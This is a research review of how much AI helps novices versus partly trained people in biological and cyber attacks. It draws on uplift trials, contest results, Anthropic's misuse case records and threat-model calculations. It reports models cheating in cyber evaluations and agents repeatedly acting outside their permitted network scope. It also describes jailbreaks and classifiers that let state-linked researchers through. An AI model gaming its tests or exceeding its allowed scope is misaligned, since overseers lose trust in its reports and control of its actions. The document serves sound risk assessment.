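Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped more when participants had more experience in biology, and found no sign that it did (P = 0.27). But they could test this only on core task 1, and the participants were mostly beginners who differed very little in experience. On a survey that scored experience from 0 to 30, 84% of them scored between 0 and 10.

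In 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answer written questions about creating biological threats, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and the students 0.25 points higher. A larger gain for biologists is what one would expect if knowledge helps people use AI, but the gains were not statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

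More recent trials have tested trained biologists but not novices. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make a plan fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan still had two critical mistakes.

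With groups of only ten or twelve, an older model can appear to beat a newer one by chance, and the people using Opus 4.5 also had four days to fit in their 16 hours instead of three. Still, a fall from 6.6 mistakes to 4.3 may matter more than it seems. If the 18 possible mistakes were independent and equally likely, an average of 6.6 would mean about a 0.03% chance of a plan with no mistakes, and an average of 4.3 about 0.7%. At an average of 1.8, the level that Anthropic had said it would consider notable, the chance would be 15%. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but when success requires getting everything right, a model can improve for a long time with almost no effect on the success rate and then start to make a large difference quite suddenly.

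Even a perfect plan would leave the laboratory work, and Anthropic stresses that this is difficult even for experts.

When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five plans by itself, with extra software tools, the plans contained an average of 4.0 critical mistakes, slightly fewer than the plans of biologists who used the model. In a second trial, ten biologists with PhDs used the model to develop their own catastrophic scenarios. The graders noticed that it sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea at length without pointing out the problem. They judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Deferring to the model had helped Zhang and colleagues' novices, whose questions had fixed answers, but it's a bad policy when the model simply builds on the user's ideas.

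Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. Several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at noticing mistakes outside their own field. Both could be true, in which case a person with partial expertise would get the most new information in the areas where they are least able to check it.

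Newer models have come out since these trials. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but said that conclusion was much less clear than for earlier models. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the Active Site trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure had begun with bad advice.

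No published laboratory trial seems to have given AI to trained biologists yet, let alone compared them with students and beginners on the same task. Active Site has said it would like to see its method extended to PhD students. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

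## How much does AI help attackers of different skill in cyber operations?

In a randomised trial in late 2025, the think tank RAND found little sign that AI helps beginners more with hacking than with biology. There was reason to expect a larger benefit in hacking, because many novices in the biology trials failed at the laboratory work, while hackers work entirely on computers, where an AI model can write the commands and, with suitable software, run them too. A few months after the trial, RAND researchers gave the trial's challenges to newer AI agents, which solved them all with almost no help.

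### Chatbots as advisers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial that the UK's AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The researchers grouped participants by skill, from novices to technical people, some of whom had a cybersecurity background.

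The main test consisted of three attack chains, each combining the stages of an attack into one long exercise. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most estimates for complete chains were not statistically significant.

The trial's results weakly suggest that novices gained more from AI than technical people did, but with only 157 participants, they are also compatible with technical people gaining more. As a rough calculation, if there were four groups of 40, and 30% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39. The 13-point gap between the novices' and technical people's gains would be even less certain, with a margin of error of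 about 30 points either way.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making every step easier. However, fewer people reach the later questions, so any gain there is harder to detect. Novices in the Active Site laboratory trial also seemed to get the most help with getting started.

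Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, and people who finished only because they had AI were probably among the slower finishers, so the actual speedup may be larger.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals made these people less efficient but can't explain most of the failures, because the other half met no refusals and hardly any of them finished the harder chains.

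*CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reported much the same result from an earlier trial, in which novices and experts tried hacking challenges with a Llama 3 model as an assistant. It found marginal benefits for novices and no significant increase in success, though the trial could have detected only a large effect.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest four weeks later. The retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model operate a computer, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, whereas the trial's participants had up to eight hours. Usage fees for all the challenges totalled less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped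 in only when a process got stuck.

The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges that nearly everyone in the trial had failed. This is likely but untested, because no novices took part in the retest. The researchers ran the agent themselves, knew that each challenge had a solution, and could recognise a stuck process. A beginner might give up sooner. Installing the program may also put some people off, though the researchers point out that a chatbot can help with that.

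In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an agent might similarly exploit a real system that its owners had only partly repaired after an earlier attack.

The retest also shows how quickly such trials go out of date. RAND's trial ended in January, and by April, before its most reassuring result was published, publicly available agents had made that result obsolete. In a paper on the methods behind these trials, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that the trials increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing AI.

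### From advising to acting

When someone uses a chatbot, they describe the situation, run the command the model suggests, and copy back the result. At each step, they have to include the relevant details and notice when the plan is no longer working. An agent runs commands itself, reads the output, and decides what to do next until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The user may only have to state the goal.

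In a hypothetical task, an attacker must get 20 steps in a row right, with no chance to correct a mistake. With a chatbot's advice, a fairly expert user who gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing, while someone who gets each step right 85% of the time has a 4% chance. If both instead give the task to an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, both have a 54% chance. The expert's advantage disappears because the agent carries out the steps for both users.

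RAND changed both the model and how people used it, so its two studies can't show which mattered more. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the model from the effect of how people use it. The researchers ran a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges and gave 41 of the participants a chat assistant based on three Claude models. During the contest, they also gave the challenges to agents using the same three models.

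The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours for about $95, which would have put it second among the human teams. The same agent scored only 1,100 with the weakest of the three models, so a good model was essential. The comparison with the human teams isn't exact, because agents could try each challenge up to three times and some contestants were not part of the study. Still, the results suggest that much of the improvement came from letting the model act, even without a newer model.

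The chat logs help explain why. People usually ran whatever the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. A specialist who reviewed some of the logs thought these users mostly passed commands and output between the model and the computer, which added delay, and that they sometimes left out important context and often contributed little judgement.

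Agents also used to need a person to keep them on track and help them recover from mistakes. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes research in which agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without help. These failures, which made the user's expertise valuable, have become less common. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts at AISI, and a second, previously unsolved exercise in 3 of 10.

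A user can also get better results by paying for more computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents got further with a larger computing budget, that the gains showed no sign of levelling off, and that using the extra computing took no technical sophistication. Anthropic concludes from its records of misuse that the old ways of telling dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones now work less well, because AI can link many parts of an attack.

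### Does AI narrow the skill gap?

Researchers use the term "skill levelling" when AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers by helping the weaker ones more. RAND's figures of 18 and 5 points would be an example if they were more certain. A more detailed test covers reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders do this to understand malicious software, and attackers do it to look for flaws.

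Basque, Doria and colleagues, in *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented in February 2026, recruited 24 novices and 24 experts. Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and wrote an explanation that the researchers marked out of 8. The main measure was

understanding rate = marks for the explanation ÷ minutes spent

With AI, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07, a 98% increase based on the unrounded rates. The difference between their rate and the experts' was no longer statistically significant. The experts' rate barely changed.

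These novices had an average of two years' experience, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers had looked for people who had already used AI for this work. The novices are therefore closer to someone with partial expertise than to a member of the public, so this is some of the most relevant evidence on what a partially informed person gains.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds. A person who earns 2 marks in 20 minutes has a higher rate than one who earns 6 in 80, but the second person understands the program much better. With only 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that novices had become as good as experts. Elsewhere, the paper gives novices' unassisted rate as 0.06, which would make the gain far smaller, but that figure may be an average over both programs.

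Results also varied a lot around the averages. Novices made up five of the ten people who did best with AI and nine of the ten who did worst. Experts analysed four standard pieces of code much faster with AI and two unusual ones much more slowly. The AI also misled some participants, including experts. Three participants reported a security flaw that didn't exist after a model had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on that code.

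The study ran in 2024 and 2025 with models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants mostly used them to summarise or rename small parts of a program. The study shows that advice can narrow a gap in understanding, but it didn't test agents that do the whole task, whose users might not need to understand the program at all.

### A contest that seemed to favour experts

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a three-day contest held in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. 120 teams using AI agents and 958 teams without AI each attempted at least one of 36 challenges. SecurityBrief summarized the results in its 2026 headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*.

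Hack The Box's own figures don't really support that headline. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of each group. Weaker teams therefore gained more in relative terms, which looks like skill levelling. The elite teams' larger gain was in speed, as those with AI solved challenges about four times as fast as those without it.

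Sources disagree about how AI affects the speed of less skilled teams. Hack The Box reports that AI made teams about 1.4 times as fast overall, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams with AI were slightly slower on average. SecurityBrief says that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Being slower doesn't clearly mean that AI hindered a team if the team also solved far more challenges.

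Which group gained more also depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. If AI raised beginners' success rate from 5% to 16% and experts' from 50% to 84.5%, the ratios would match those Hack The Box reported, but experts would have gained 34.5 points and beginners only 11. A group that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, so the ratio falls with skill partly because skilled groups have less room to improve.

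A larger problem is that Hack The Box sorted teams by how well they did in the contest, not by what their members knew beforehand, so a team of beginners with an excellent agent would have counted as elite. Teams also weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the top 5% of the AI teams was only six teams. The company concludes that employers should train staff to direct and check AI. That may be good advice, but the company sells such training. The contest is reasonable evidence that teams with AI could solve many challenges, but it tells us little about how much expertise helped them.

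Tang and colleagues asked people about their knowledge beforehand and found that familiarity with AI mattered too. Among people who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot for security challenges, 64% achieved middling or high scores. Among those with little experience of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. The highest scorers tended to have both kinds of experience. The researchers measured experience with AI by how many security challenges people had solved with it, so they were probably measuring some hacking skill as well.

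People new to AI also received 91% of the refusals in the chat logs. If that holds outside the contest, chatbot safeguards may slow inexperienced users much more than experienced ones.

### What a skilled person can still add

The strongest evidence that human skill still matters comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone then had eight hours to test an identical practice network.

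| | With an agent | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The agent working alone outscored the average person who had the same agent, but the highest individual score, 158, went to someone without AI. The agent working alone never got beyond the outer part of the network and kept working on one target that had yielded many minor results. Some people told their agents to move on from unproductive targets. One person kept going after the agent reported that nothing was left to try, and then got in, while another accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

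However, Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once. If it had the same 65% chance of getting in as people with an agent, a single run would fail about a third of the time. They also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that is less capable than the leading closed ones. And since all the participants were penetration testers, the study can't show whether a novice would have known when to overrule the agent.

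Knowledge of the target can also help. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents succeeded noticeably more often when researchers gave them partial information about a system's weaknesses, though one type of hint made no difference by itself. A person who can supply such information probably still has an advantage, at least on tasks the agent can't reliably finish alone. The person can add little on tasks as easy for the agent as RAND's challenges now are.

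This suggests that expertise still matters, but mainly on harder targets. In the trial with chatbots, even people with some cybersecurity background struggled with challenges that an agent can now complete for someone with no background. On Yu and colleagues' larger network, being able to decide where to look next still seemed to help. If agents keep improving, that advantage may shrink too.

### Practice targets and real defenders

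Almost all of this evidence comes from undefended targets. In a typical challenge, the system has a flaw planted for participants to find. Real systems may have no usable flaw, and their owners may notice an attack and stop it. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or soon will be able to. The retest makes this plausible for old, known flaws, but provides less evidence about well-maintained networks with staff who respond to alarms.

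Agents may also be easy to notice. In Yu and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 people with an agent tried to act outside the part of the network they had permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without one. The group with agents made 505 of these attempts, and the other group made 8. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but hundreds of stray actions could give a defender more chances to notice the attack. Nobody in the study was trying to detect the attacks, so it can't show how many would have succeeded against a defender.

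Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Getting the answer by a shortcut doesn't necessarily show that a model could carry out the attack.

None of the trials with human participants measured how much AI helps defenders, who can use the same agents to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for tests with active defenders, though these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes test networks in which AI attackers and defenders operate at the same time. It also cites a study by Balassone and colleagues, who found that attackers had no statistically significant advantage in contests where both sides used AI. Outside such contests, defenders won't always have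 an agent or the time to act on what it finds.

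## Does recorded misuse come from novices or from people with some expertise?

Trials can't show who misuses AI in practice, because researchers choose who takes part. AI companies have more direct evidence, since they can see what people ask their models to do, and some publish the cases they catch. In the published biology cases, the users were trained scientists. In the cybercrime cases, users ranged from people who could hardly write code to professional spies, with many in between. But companies catch only some misuse and publish only some of the cases they catch, so the published cases are poor evidence of how common each kind of user is.

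The main record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, it is the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons.

### Five cases in biology

All five biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

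| Who used Claude | What Claude helped with | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists from civilian and military institutions, through a shared platform | Editing research documents | Blocked an earlier request for help with a grant application |
| A researcher studying a virus | Analysing data, planning studies and writing up | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| An applicant for virus research at a state-linked laboratory | Writing a whole grant application | Let it through |
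| A toxin researcher with state support | Computer-based design with medical aims | Let most of it through |
| A toxin researcher in a national programme | Computer-based design and progress reports | Let most of it through |

These people already had much of what novices lack. The grant applicant described having access to high-containment facilities, and the researcher in the second case probably belonged to a group with samples of the virus.

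That researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, yet Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited. It describes the help as mainly clerical, with data analysis and study planning. The researcher used two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic thinks a stronger one would have helped substantially more.

The grant applicant did have a stronger model, Opus 5, which drafted the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the statistical plan. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this improved the research. Without Claude, a specialist might have written much the same thing in a few weeks, in which case Claude mostly saved labour, or might not have had a workable idea. It's impossible to tell which from the conversation alone.

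The purpose of the work is also unclear. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying the company doesn't know whether the research planned at a military institute was for weapons. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Weber may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

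One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identities of some toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. This looks suspicious, though people doing sensitive or competitive research can have ordinary reasons for it. The researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

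### Why safeguards let some of the work through

Anthropic designed its biology classifier to stop novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons capable of causing a catastrophe. This made sense when its models were too weak to help a specialist much. The company says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biology. It can no longer say this of its newest models, and it has put stricter limits on some of them, notably Claude Fable 5.

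The classifier worked roughly as Anthropic intended. It blocked the military institute's request and moved the virus researcher to weaker models. But the toxin researchers were working on new compounds, not known weapons, and gave mostly medical reasons. The grant application was about making a virus less harmful. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful, and the classifier could not reliably tell which the applicant wanted.

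A filter of this kind depends on dangerous requests looking different from ordinary ones. That is most likely when a novice asks for everything at once. A person with some training can ask about one narrow technical problem that thousands of honest scientists may share. Blocking all such requests would stop a lot of useful research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such areas, and that the company should offer its models' strongest biology abilities only to vetted users.

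The five cases show that a safeguard can work well against the people its designers had in mind while letting more knowledgeable users get a good deal of help. But none of this shows that a partially informed attacker has got past the safeguards, because the cases involved trained people whose intentions nobody has established.

### One person doing the work of a team

Anthropic's main claim about cyber operations is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It describes campaigns by a lone political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator. It says each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

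In the spring of 2026, the activist targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets, then built a searchable database of people linked to a political movement. In another case, criminals who had broken into a software company collected login credentials for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says that such criminals very often may not understand the systems they enter.

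CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises this as AI removing the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. But a person who uses AI to do the work of a team may still be skilled. If AI lets an expert attack 40 organisations a month instead of two, it has replaced a lot of labour. It has replaced expertise if it lets someone who couldn't attack any organisations attack one. The second case adds far fewer attacks but is better evidence that attackers need less skill.

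The report doesn't consistently separate novices from people with some expertise. It presents the activist as an example of AI turning low-level political hackers into serious threats, but gives little information about what the activist could do before using Claude. The activist also found and exploited a previously undocumented flaw with Claude's help, which could mean that Claude helped a great deal or that the activist was already fairly skilled.

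A Chinese-speaking espionage group provides a clearer example of partial expertise. Two of its members were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted around 50 organisations, and one of its automated projects found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month. CyberScoop says the two undergraduates ran the operation, but Anthropic identifies them only as two of the operators, so more experienced people may have been involved.

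People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. Anthropic therefore warns against assuming that the most automated attacks do the most harm.

Google similarly found that both criminals and state-sponsored hackers were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, September 2026). Again, "lesser-resourced" attackers need not be unskilled.

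### The less skilled criminals of 2025

A year earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had put more emphasis on people who lacked technical ability. Anthropic (2025) summarised one of its main findings as criminals "with few technical skills" doing work that would previously have required years of training. The full report shows a wide range of skill, as the more recent one does:

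| Report | Who | What they seemed to bring | What Claude added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | North Korean remote workers with false identities | Little ability to code or write professional English | Most of the technical work and communication |
| 2025 | A seller of ransomware, which locks victims' files | Basic coding and a presence on criminal forums | The difficult parts of the program |
| 2025 | A Russian-speaking developer of malicious software | Strong knowledge of how Windows works | Much of the programming |
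| 2025 | A hacker apparently linked to China | Expertise in several kinds of system | Help at almost every stage |
| 2026 | The espionage group with two undergraduates | Some formal training and work experience | Continuous research and automation |
| 2026 | Russian state-linked spies | Professional experience | Automation of much of the operation |

The North Korean workers are the strongest evidence that AI can replace skill. They got jobs at technology companies and had to produce work that satisfied their employers. North Korea previously trained such workers for years. Anthropic's reconstructed examples of their questions include how to use an email program and what a smiley emoticon means. But they weren't isolated beginners, because they belonged to a state-backed scheme that began before people adopted large language models.

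The ransomware seller asked $400 to $1,200 for packages that Anthropic thinks they could not have built or repaired alone, but they had some coding ability and evidently knew where to find buyers. The Russian-speaking developer, by contrast, understood the system well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Both are closer to partial experts than to novices.

Anthropic infers what people can't do from what they ask for. This works fairly well when someone asks very basic questions, but less well when someone gives a model a difficult job, because skilled programmers now routinely hand over work they could do themselves.

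Comparing the two reports does not establish either that the typical misuser became more skilled or that skill stopped mattering, because Anthropic selected the 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found. By then, a criminal with little skill using AI to write malicious software was no longer novel.

### Many novices or fewer experts?

Some people think novices matter most because there are so many of them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that biological terrorism has been rare and weak mainly because the technology was out of reach. It also argues that if AI made biological weapons widely available, most of the risk would come from the many poorly resourced people and groups who would want to use them.

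Others worry more about people who already have training. In the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Audrey Kurth Cronin (2022) wrote that the most significant new risks of biological attack come largely from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives, groups backed by hostile states, and people experimenting irresponsibly. Hersman and Nelson (2026) similarly argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist making a pandemic virus and too little on states and organised groups.

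Some recorded misuse has involved people with expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI attributed the deadly letter attacks of 2001 in the United States to a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory. A model will also probably become dangerous in the hands of people with some expertise before it does in the hands of novices, because someone who lacks one piece of a project needs less help than someone who lacks all of them. Waiting for novices to succeed in trials would therefore mean noticing the danger late.

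Whether numbers or training matters more depends a great deal on how hard the task is. Suppose that 100 million people have no relevant training and 100,000 have a lot, and that one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm. That gives 100 untrained attackers and an average of 0.1 trained ones. If an untrained attacker has a 10% chance of getting each step right and a trained one has a 70% chance, the expected number of successful attacks is:

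| Steps required | By untrained attackers | By trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.017 |

Untrained attackers cause more harm when a task has three steps or fewer, because there are so many of them, while trained attackers cause more when it has four or more. If AI took over one step of a four-step task for everyone, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold among untrained attackers but only about 1.4 times among trained ones, and a successful attacker would then more likely be untrained.

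Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found the same pattern with a more careful model, in which a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak. If a biological attack happened, the culprit would probably be one of the powerful few. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most, so AI could make several easy steps easier without changing much if it does not make the hardest one easier.

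So the two sides may disagree more about how much AI can help than about the people it helps. Those who expect AI to remove most of the difficult steps should worry about novices, while those who expect it to fill a few gaps should worry more about people who already have most of the expertise they need.

The calculation also assumes that trained people are no more likely than anyone else to want mass harm, which leaves out governments. A state can assign hundreds of scientists to a weapons programme without any of them wanting to kill anyone, and some may not know what the programme is for.

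### How well do the cases fit?

The biology cases only partly fit the concern about expertise. Trained people linked to states were getting help with research that could be dangerous. But nobody has shown that they were attackers, and there is little sign that Claude supplied anything crucial they lacked. In at least one case, it mostly saved a capable person some time.

The conventional weapons cases, also in Anthropic's September report, are a better example of AI filling a gap. In all four weapons development cases, people already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, and used Claude for the software. A group developing guided rockets in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its test firing of a rocket appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Partial experts could therefore get help with the skills they lacked and still not have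 a working weapon.

The recorded cases of lone attackers who used AI in violent plots involve conventional attacks, not biological ones. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) mentions the January 2025 bombing of a Cybertruck in Las Vegas and a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Law enforcement called the bombing the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Sandberg and Nelson's model would roughly predict this pattern of conventional attacks, since they take fewer difficult steps. But the Las Vegas bomber was a serving US special forces soldier, so he is a poor example of a novice.

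Recorded cybercrime involves both novices and people with some expertise. The North Korean workers had little technical skill but still managed to keep their jobs. The ransomware seller and the students had some skill and used AI to do considerably more with it. Professional spies also used AI. AI may already handle many of the steps in an ordinary attack, which would explain this mixture because less skilled people could then carry out attacks without experts becoming any less capable. RAND's agents solved practice challenges that had defeated nearly everyone in its earlier trial, which also fits this explanation.

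### Who gets into the record

A record of notable cases can easily mislead readers about who misuses AI. Suppose a company catches 950 novices and 50 skilled users. If it publishes one in a thousand of the novices' cases, because most are dull, and one in five of the skilled users' cases, it will publish about one novice case and ten skilled ones. About 90% of the published cases would involve skilled users, even though 95% of the people caught were novices.

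In biology, the way Anthropic looked for misuse probably made this worse. The people in its cases were getting around its ban on users in certain regions, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for banning both toxin researchers. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search limited to those institutions will find scientists who work for states. A student in a permitted country who asked a few alarming questions and gave up after a refusal would probably not become a case study. The absence of novices from the five cases is therefore very weak evidence that novices aren't trying.

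Some biases could instead cause the record to undercount skilled people. Anthropic observes that people who state a harmful purpose openly tend to be less sophisticated, while more capable ones hide it in plausible research, so it may miss the most skilled users. Companies also can't see the conversations of people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Doing so takes some technical knowledge, so this may also leave skilled people out of the record.

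*What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is much wider than a handful of chosen cases, but it still includes only people whom one company caught misusing its own models.

*AI Hacking Incidents (2026)* collects reports from many organisations. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since 2023 in which attackers had used AI or credibly appeared to have used it, including 177 from 2026. Its compilers considered the use of AI confirmed in 146 of them. Only one independent publisher had reported what happened in 201 of the attacks, or about 70%.

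The share of listed attacks in which AI reportedly did some of the attacking itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. This fits the trial results, but some of the rise could be because companies looked harder for such attacks and found them more interesting to write about. The compilers warn that their counts cover only attacks that people noticed and wrote up.

The effects of misuse are easier to confirm in cyber operations than in biology. After a data theft, the company can often check its own systems, and the criminals may post the data online. But Anthropic can't follow a scientist from a grant application into the laboratory, and it doesn't treat its cases as evidence that biological attacks using Claude are imminent. Hersman and Nelson describe a related gap, in which governments have classified intelligence about who might want biological weapons, AI companies have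 data on what people ask their models, and neither can easily combine the two.

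## How do these findings combine into a threat model?

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what access and skill, by what kind of route, and against which defences. It can connect findings that are otherwise largely unrelated. Deeb and Roger measured what stays in a model's weights, Active Site measured what novices manage in a laboratory, and Anthropic recorded whom it caught. Each finding helps with part of estimating the risk of an attack, but none is an estimate of that risk by itself.

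### The parts and how they depend on one another

A low-stakes example is a student who plans to cheat in a history exam by getting withheld dates out of a model. The actors are the student and however many others might try the same thing. Their prior knowledge might be 10 of the 100 dates and enough sense of the period to notice an implausible answer. Access covers whether they can only chat with a hosted model or can download and retrain an open-weight one, and for how long. The task is everything they have to do, including remembering the dates and writing a decent essay. Safeguards include the model's refusals and the invigilator in the exam room. An analyst uses these factors to estimate the chance of success, and the harm from each success is one undeserved grade.

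A change in one part of the threat model often changes how to interpret the others. For example, a student who lacks 90 dates needs a long, cooperative exchange with the AI model, while one who lacks three may need only a short one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a link of this kind. The company expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) that work across the whole subject and keep working. It had earlier predicted that effective, publicly known ones would be available on at most 10–20% of days. As of February 2026, it had not heard of any for more than six months.

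If such a jailbreak were available on a random one in ten days, someone who needed 30 days of help would take about 300 days to get it, while someone who needed one day would wait about 10. The safeguard is a much smaller obstacle to the second person, who may have needed less help because they knew more at the start. Anthropic acknowledges it would be less confident in its safeguards if short exchanges turned out to help a lot.

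### Expected harm

The simplest way to put the parts together is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

With 10 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and 1,000 units of harm per success, expected harm is 200 units a year. If a new model doubles the chance of success, expected harm doubles to 400. But if twice as many people also try because the odds are better, expected harm is 20 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 800, four times the original. Human trials can measure only the change in the chance of success, because the researchers decide how many people make an attempt.

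The number of attempts may not rise in proportion to the chance of success. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. People with these preferences probably wouldn't adopt a method whose chance of success had risen from 2% to 4%, since it would still nearly always fail. Attempts might barely change for years and then rise quickly once the method became reliable.

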